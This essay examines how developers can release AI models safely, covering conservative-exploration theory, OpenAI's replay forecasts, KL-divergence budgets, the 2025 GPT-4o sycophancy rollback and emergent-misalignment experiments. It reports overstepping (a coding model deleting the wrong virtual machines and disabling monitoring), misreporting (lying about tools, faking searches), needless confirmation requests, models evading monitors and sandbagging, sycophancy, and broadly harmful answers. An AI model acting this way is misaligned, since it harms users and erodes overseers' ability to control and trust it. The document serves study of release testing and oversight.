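With n rounds and K alternatives to the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

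√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only with the logarithm of n. Ordinary UCB has the first part of this regret without any floor. The second part is the price of the floor, and cutting α from 0.05 to 0.01 makes it five times as large.

The obvious alternative is for a company to run the baseline until it has built up enough margin to cover any later loss, and then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that it multiplies the whole regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is about 29 when the baseline's average reward is 0.7 and α is 0.05. Conservative UCB uses the margin as it builds up, which adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

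No algorithm can avoid the charge altogether. Provided that n is large enough, and μ₀ not too close to 0 or 1, any algorithm that respects the floor will face some set of rewards on which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K / (51.5 αμ₀) and √(Kn) / 7.2

This matches the upper bound up to constants and the factor L. For ten alternatives, a baseline of 0.7 and α of 0.01, the loss caused by the constraint is the larger term until about round 4,000, after which the ordinary loss from learning is larger. A busy website gets through 4,000 rounds quickly, but a hospital department might need years.

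These are worst cases. The extra loss is small when the baseline is already close to the best arm and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the learner discards them quickly and loses little while it saves. If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, the version of the algorithm for that setting has an extra loss that grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

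In practice, much of the regret added by the floor comes from loose estimates. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated an idealised learner that was given its exact budget, and its regret was almost the same as with no floor at all. They then improved the real algorithm by tightening its estimate of past rewards. They also changed what it did when the most promising arm was too risky, so that it tried the most promising arm that was safe enough instead of returning to the baseline. In a million-round simulation with α at 0.05, the two changes together cut regret by 51%, and the tighter estimate alone cut it by 43%.

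The same paper relaxes the floor so that it applies only at fixed checkpoints, as when a manager reviews results every few days. Between checkpoints, the learner may fall below the floor as long as it can recover by the next one. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the regret bound no longer includes an extra term for the floor. This is consistent with the lower bound, because over long periods the larger of its two terms is the regret that learning incurs even without a floor. But customers who arrive while the learner is below the floor still get worse service.

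### Different users and lasting consequences

A real system usually does different things for different users. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a formula links the features of a user and an option to the reward, so a trial with one user also gives evidence about others. With this shared evidence, the learner returns to the baseline only a finite number of times, and the total reward it loses by doing so does not grow with time. The loss is smaller when the baseline is nearly optimal and larger when α is small. In a simulation with 100 options, an ordinary algorithm fell below the floor in a significant number of the first 1,000 rounds, while the conservative one never did.

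Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) found in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that staying at or above the baseline is harder when actions have lasting consequences. In a bandit problem, returning to the baseline starts rebuilding the budget at once, but in a sequential task, a trial may have left the system in a state where the baseline does badly. In one of their tests, a manager orders stock each month. If a trial policy overfills the warehouse, the manager still has to pay for storage after returning to the baseline policy, until the goods sell.

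The learner may therefore need to use the baseline for a number of steps that grows with √T, where T is the total number of steps. Total regret still grows at the same rate as it would without the floor. But the proof assumes that the system can eventually get from any situation to any other, whichever policy it follows. Under that assumption no trial can do permanent damage, so the result does not cover a trial that kills a patient or leaks a secret. The analysis is much simpler when each task ends after a fixed number of steps and starts again. In that case, the number of tasks run on the baseline grows only logarithmically.

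All these methods let earlier good performance offset later losses, which makes little sense for some kinds of harm. A robot that falls and breaks while learning to walk is no better off for having walked well the day before. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the expected reward of every single task to stay above the floor. Its StepMix algorithm starts each task with the baseline policy and switches to the new policy for the last few steps. As evidence accumulates, it switches earlier in the task. If switching one step earlier is too risky, it does so only some of the time. The constraint again adds to the ordinary regret rather than multiplying it.

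The performance floor has to lie some amount below the baseline, and the performance lost to this constraint grows without limit as that amount shrinks to zero. An earlier lower bound, which applies to any algorithm for this problem, grows in the same way. If the floor is exactly at the baseline, a learner that has only its own trials to learn from may never leave the baseline. This is the formal version of the lock-in objection. A developer who wants the strict rule without this result needs other evidence, such as records in which the baseline itself varied or tests that involve no real users.

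### A trap for small steps

Small steps can keep a developer on a worse system even when it knows the exact value of every option. Consider an assistant that writes a file in one step and reads it back in the next. The old routine uses format A for both steps and earns 0.7, while a new routine uses format B for both and earns 0.9. Writing in one format and reading in the other earns nothing.

Suppose that the developer introduces B gradually, by having the assistant choose it with probability p at each step, independently. The assistant follows the old routine with probability (1 − p)² and the new one with probability p², so its average reward is

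0.7(1 − p)² + 0.9p²

The table compares this with giving the whole new routine to a share p of users, which earns 0.7(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.7 + 0.2p.

| p | Choosing B independently at each step | Giving a share p of users the whole new routine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.01 | 0.686 | 0.702 |
| 0.05 | 0.634 | 0.710 |
| 0.10 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| 0.44 | 0.394 | 0.788 |
| 0.875 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
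| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

With independent choices, the reward stays below 0.7 until p reaches 0.875. A gate that compares each small step with the old routine will correctly reject all of these versions, because each one is worse, and more data would only confirm the rejection. Tolerating a small loss helps little. With a floor fixed at 95% of the old reward, p can rise only to about 0.026. The blended policies in Thomas and colleagues' marketing algorithm can have the same problem.

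The trap depends on the two choices being independent. If the assistant checks the file's format before reading it, the second step always matches the first, and even a small probability of B in the first step brings an improvement. The danger is greatest when the parts of a change work only together but the developer varies them separately, for instance because two teams release their components on their own schedules.

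### The whole change for a few users

In Li and colleagues' terms, a step mixture is a policy that chooses between the old and new routines at every step, and an episodic mixture is one that keeps to a single routine for the whole task. In the file example, the episodic mixture improves on the old routine at any value of p, however small. It changes behaviour a lot while keeping exposure small.

Giving the whole new routine to a small share of users also sacrifices far less reward to gather evidence. Suppose the developer wants 2,500 examples of the whole routine from a million tasks. With independent choices, p has to be 0.05, since 0.05² is 0.0025, and the average reward drops from 0.7 to 0.634. Giving the whole routine to 0.25% of users yields the same number of examples, and the average rises slightly, to 0.7005. Even with the cautious safety margin of Metelli and colleagues, 2,500 examples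 are enough to certify a reward of about 0.81. The developer could then replace the old routine with the new one in a single release.

So the lock-in objection is strong against a rule that permits only small changes in behaviour, but weaker against one that allows a change of any size once there is evidence for it. The strict rule, however, forbids even the small trial that would supply the evidence.

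The calculation also assumes that the new routine is better, which is known only in hindsight. If the routine earned nothing, giving it to 0.25% of users would lower the average by less than 0.002, but all 2,500 of those tasks would fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix, their algorithm based on episodic mixtures, meets the floor only on average over the random draw, so the policy that a particular user receives may fall below it.

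Average performance is a poor guide when a single failure is intolerable. Suppose a new version causes irreparable harm in one task out of 1,000. A trial of 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of causing that harm. Otherwise, the developer sees no failure and learns very little. A trial of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly expose the problem, but only by causing the harm about ten times. Staged exposure therefore suits failures that are common enough to show up early and mild enough to reverse.

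It also assumes that users don't depend on one another. If they exchange files, the trap can recur when one person has format A and another has format B, and the developer would then have to switch whole groups of users at once.

### How many releases it takes

Regret measures what is lost in each round, but it leaves out the work each release requires, such as internal tests, approvals and sometimes changes to hardware. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring learning algorithms by how many different policies they put into use to collect data. Standard methods do very badly on this measure. SAC, a widely used algorithm, changes its policy after every record it collects, which means 100,000 to a million releases on common test problems.

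Their own algorithm, BREMEN, learned to control four simulated robots in only 5 to 10 releases, starting from random behaviour. Each release collected 100,000 or 200,000 records, which BREMEN used to train several simulators of the robot's world. It then improved the policy inside those simulators, starting from a copy of the policy that had collected the latest data. It limited the size of every training step, since a policy that strays too far from the data can exploit the simulators' mistakes. But it took many such steps between releases, so the change that reached the robot could be large. Limiting the number of releases also meant using more data, since SAC needed far fewer records when its releases were unlimited. And nothing guaranteed that each BREMEN release would perform at least as well as the one before.

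Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied the minimum number of releases needed to find a nearly optimal policy when each release provides a large but not astronomical number of records. Their tasks have H steps, and d numerical features describe each situation and action. If each release must be a single policy with no randomness, the number of releases needed in the worst case grows in proportion to d × H. If a release may mix policies, as when a developer gives different versions to different users, the number grows roughly with H alone.

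Huang and colleagues also give algorithms that come close to these limits. For a task with 20 steps and 10 features, the guarantee for fixed policies allows for 401 releases, while the algorithm that mixes policies needs 20. Trying many variants at once on small groups can greatly reduce the number of releases, although the mixing algorithm needs more records when some situations are hard to reach.

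The number of releases cannot fall to a constant, because later steps stay hidden until the earlier ones work. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in stages. If the first stage doesn't help, patients may refuse to go on, and doctors learn little about the second. Each release reveals only a few more steps. A single release would be enough only with an exponentially large number of records, which is also why importance weights fail on long tasks.

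These results sharpen the objection about delay. If testing a release and collecting its records takes a month, 20 releases take 20 months and 401 take more than 33 years. At Cursor's fastest pace, 401 releases would take about 12 weeks. How much a rule of small changes slows progress therefore depends heavily on how long each check takes. That time matters even more where people die under the current system, as on the roads. Huang and colleagues left open how to keep the number of releases small while imposing a safety requirement on each one.

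## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before release

A developer who wants to know how a new chatbot will behave can put it in situations that the current one has already faced and grade what it writes. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, which it announced in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

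1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Add anything important to the list and freeze the graders. A grader is a language model with fixed instructions for spotting one kind of fault. The share of replies in which it finds the fault is the forecast.
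5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

If a grader finds harassment in 20 of 200,000 new replies, the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2. Importance weights would give a far less precise estimate, because they can reduce a million long replies to the equivalent of a few dozen. In a replay, the candidate writes its own replies, so each one counts in full even if it differs greatly from the old model's. A developer can therefore use the old model's records to check large changes in behaviour as well as small ones.

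As in any replay, however, the records don't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. Graders judge the replies in place of users, and they can count lies and rule violations but can't measure whether people got the help they came for. The replay also covers only faults that someone has listed or the audit has found. OpenAI's 20 categories didn't include general flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

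The replayed conversations also reflect how people used the old model. They contain the old model's replies, unless the chosen message is the first one, and people asked for what they believed the old model could do. OpenAI simulates only one reply per conversation, which leaves out how the user and the new model would adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

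OpenAI's check uses evidence close to what the strict rule requires, drawn from real use of the current system, but it reaches decisions differently. Williams and colleagues set no pass mark. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the forecasts as a complement to adversarial tests, and OpenAI has used them in some release decisions.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

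The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in text before they answer. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. The graders looked for 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding tool Codex, so the results may not hold for those uses.

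For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, so those rates could not have influenced the forecasts. However, the final forecasts came too late to inform the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

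Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One, which OpenAI already used, tests models on "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes that each fault will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model.

In 13 cases across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. None of the four models had failed any challenging prompt about extremism, so those prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

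The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
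| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. A gate that compared that forecast with the old rate would have recorded a large improvement, even though the actual rate more than tripled.

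Across all 20 faults, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test found no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were correct, so common faults affect it most. The replay's largest gain, on lying about tools, almost exactly cancelled its largest loss, on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

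Among faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 cases. This comparison favours the replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in every such case. A developer also cannot know before release which faults will change that much. But a forecast of no change can never show that a new version is worse, so it cannot serve as a release gate, however accurate it is on average.

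The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to notice when a fault triples, but not to show that a candidate is no more than a few per cent worse, which is the usual requirement under the strict rule.

The audit for unlisted faults also had a modest success. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared in that model. This was a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000.

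### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. In a perfect simulation, its faults would be as common as they were in real use, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. They also compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from GPT-5.2's period to measure the effect of using conversations from an older model.

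The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and it has since fixed this. The finding supports part of the reasoning behind the strict rule, because conversations with the old model were a fair guide to conversations with the new one. But the four models came out within about seven months of each other, and people used them in much the same way.

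The rate of a typical fault varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. If a gate compares a forecast with last quarter's average, a change in what people ask could therefore look like a change in the model. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

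### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Language models often recognise a test, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass a release gate and then misbehave in use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
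| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | up to 27% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Models can recognize conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Replayed conversations lack these signs because real people wrote the messages. Models were slightly less likely to suspect a test in the replay than in real use. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that this difference arises because unexpected tool errors make a model suspect a test.

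These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.2 behaved much better in the replay because it detected that it was being tested. They are weaker evidence about later models, which may detect subtler signs of a test. Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing that it might be in a test.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder when a model uses tools as well as writing text. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, change them and send requests over a network. The developer can rarely restore all the files and network services to their original state. Running an unreleased model on live systems instead would risk the damage that the check is meant to prevent.

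Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex when it ran on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, where 50% is chance.

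Fault rates in simulated GPT-5.4 runs were also close to those in real runs. But the original run helps the imitator less when the new model takes very different actions, because that run doesn't contain their results. So for agents, as with importance weights, a small change in behaviour is easier to check than a large one.

### Checks by outsiders

Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat its forecasts. Williams and colleagues tried forecasting instead from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 64% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time.

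Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although people wrote those messages before anyone had seen the fault. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if the new model shows it on ordinary requests. But for six faults most relevant to agentic work, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little such work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

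Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A regulator could use this kind of replay to look for large, common problems in an ordinary chatbot, but not to certify that an update is no worse than the previous version.

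### The forecasts in later releases

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. The cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 included experimental estimates. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the new model answer recent GPT-5.4 conversations before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives fuller forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, but none for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna.

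This time OpenAI replayed the same conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two simulations, which cancels some of their shared errors. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so one or two of these findings could be due to chance. It judged the rise in sexual content acceptable because the rate was still low. A strict rule applied to each fault separately would have delayed the model's release until OpenAI had fixed the increase or shown that it was due to chance.

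The replay of internal coding work gave a clearer warning. It indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than the baseline did. Examples include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and later acknowledged that work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI still released the model, noting that such actions remained rare and advising people to supervise its work as a coding agent.

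The card also shows how easily the method's last step, checking forecasts against actual behavior, can fail. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts. It promised to prioritize this check in later cards. For now, most of the published evidence on accuracy comes from the four models in the original study. Simulated coding runs had also become a little easier to spot, winning 42% of comparisons with real ones.

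OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, again used a replay of coding work. In more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that followed the strict rule could have skipped Sol and gone from GPT-5.5 to a later model, but its users would have waited at least eight weeks for Sol's improvements, including much better answers to clinicians' health questions.

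### Rare and concealed failures

OpenAI estimates that its method can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that fault would occur about ten times a day. This hardly matters if the fault is a rude reply, but help with a biological weapon could matter more than everything the graders count.

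Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the results for the oversampling. If every instance of the fault fell within a recognisable 1% of conversations, a million replays drawn only from that 1% would contain about ten instances, a hundred times as many as expected in a random sample of the same size. The method works only when the developer knows roughly where to look, so it doesn't help find a fault that occurs in ordinary requests.

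A model may also conceal a fault. Graders read the model's reasoning when checking for misaligned behaviour, because a lie often looks like an honest mistake until the reasoning shows that the model knew the statement was false. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Fewer flags could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better. Astra's results on other alignment tests suggest that it behaves better, but a correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

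### A budget for change

If sampling can't find a rare fault, a developer might try to rule it out by limiting how far the new model may move from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = sum over all possible replies of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give to a reply. For each reply that the new model writes, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write it than the old one, then averages the results. The average is zero if the models are identical. Developers already use this measure in reinforcement learning to keep a language model close to the one that training started from. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) calls such limits a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, though they also rule out the best ones.

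Because KL divergence is an average, a change in a rare reply barely affects it. Suppose the old model would give a disastrous reply once in a trillion cases and the new one gives it once in a million, while the relative probabilities of all other replies stay the same. The divergence is about 0.000013. The assistant that raises its probability of asking a question from 0.10 to 0.11 makes a harmless change, but its divergence is about 0.00054 for a single step, some 40 times as large. Even if the old model's probability of the disastrous reply had been 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence would be only about 0.0001.

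Participants in an online debate about *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether such a limit could make releases safe. The essay argues that developers will have to get a powerful system right on the first critical try, without the unlimited retries that science usually allows. One participant answered that developers can raise the stakes and the system's autonomy a little at a time, with each model helping people supervise the next. Among other measures, they could gradually increase the KL divergence they allow from a policy known to be safe.

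A critic described this as giving each update a KL budget and objected that the budget would stop random errors but not a system that optimises. A random change with a divergence of 0.000013 would almost never fall on the one reply that does the damage, but a training process that searches for reward, or a system with harmful aims of its own, may concentrate the whole change on that reply. The critic suspected that every safe policy has some unsafe policy within a reasonable distance, because a policy can be dangerous in only a small part of its behaviour.

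The participant who had proposed the limit replied that gradual release was still much safer than giving an untried model a task with unprecedented stakes. Current models also learn most of their concepts by predicting text, before they are trained to pursue goals, so the later training may leave those concepts largely intact. The critic agreed that gradual release was safer but doubted that developers could manage it, and guessed that goal-directed training would most alter the concepts closest to the goals. If the first participant is right, dangerous changes are less likely to arise, but the budget would still not reveal one that did.

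*RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* gives the critic's side formal support. It considers an advanced agent that has to stay close, in KL divergence, to a model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. The paper shows in theory that when this model reasons by Bayes' rule, the limit on divergence doesn't reliably control the agent. The result applies to an idealised predictor, so it doesn't prove that the limits in current training fail, but it does count against treating a small divergence as a guarantee of safety.

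A developer could limit the divergence in every situation instead of on average. If the new model always gave the disastrous reply in a situation that arises once in a million conversations, the average would remain tiny, but the divergence in that situation would be about 28. The developer would have to find the situation to measure its divergence, so the limits of sampling would still apply.

Some situations are missing from the records because they could not have arisen with the old model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Critics of gradual release expect such jumps. In the debate over the KL budget, the critic gave the example of a network that memorises the products of small numbers until, during training, it learns how to multiply and can suddenly handle far larger ones. If a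 new model could run a company's servers for weeks without help, people would start asking it to, but a million conversations with a model that couldn't would contain almost no such requests. Replaying the same records more times or sampling risky conversations more heavily would not supply the missing requests.

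## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release gate can also miss a fault that appears in everyday conversations if none of its tests measure it. This happened in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. An update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. The update passed OpenAI's checks, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to all users.

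OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company prepares such updates. By then OpenAI had released five major updates aimed at GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Engineers often test many minor changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one new model and evaluate it. During training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well.

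The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and users sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them.

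To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply's score and each of three changes adds 0.4. The reply then loses 0.6 points overall with one change and 0.2 with two, but gains 0.2 with all three, so training starts to favour flattery. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would see a model that still avoided flattery.

### Why the update passed

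OpenAI evaluated the combined model in four ways. Offline evaluations used prepared questions to test maths, coding, chat and personality. Internal experts talked with the model to judge whether it behaved as intended, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A small A/B test compared ratings, preferences and usage among real users.

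*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. Daily return had become an important measure of success at the company.

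The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had tested well.

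None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it shared a bias with the training. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to help judge it, and a 2023 Anthropic study cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* found that models of human preferences often rate well-written sycophantic replies above more accurate ones.

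In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may dislike a new tone that most users would welcome, and a developer that stopped every release over a vague objection would lose many good ones. The more practical remedy would have been to measure, before release, what the testers objected to, for example by having people or a grading model compare how often HH and its predecessor praised bad ideas.

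The strict release rule would not necessarily have stopped the update either. A sycophantic policy can appear better than the baseline if success in the records means thumbs ratings or return visits. Replaying logged conversations would have helped only if a grader checked the new replies for flattery. A limit on how far the new model's replies could differ from the old one's might have worked better, since flattery affected many ordinary replies and testers noticed the new tone. But it would also have flagged a welcome change of tone.

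### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the reversal on 29 April.

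In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May promised changes to the gate itself:

- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a release even when A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
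- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI made the last promise because it had wrongly expected the update to be fairly subtle and so had not announced it proactively. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

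### Narrow training, broad effects

OpenAI has not published how much training the April update involved, so the case shows only that an update OpenAI expected to be subtle changed the model's behaviour a great deal. Laboratory experiments give cleaner evidence because researchers control the training. The most striking experiments demonstrate emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

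Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seemed to learn something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it.

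Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then showed, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that the effect also occurs outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For every question it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions, counting responses that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

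Copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad training data.

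In the experiment closest to the April update, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model, o3-mini, with a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The model received only scores for its own answers, with no examples to copy, yet it became misaligned on unrelated questions. A thumbs rating also gives a model only a score. The comparison is limited because Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to reward answers that users found helpful.

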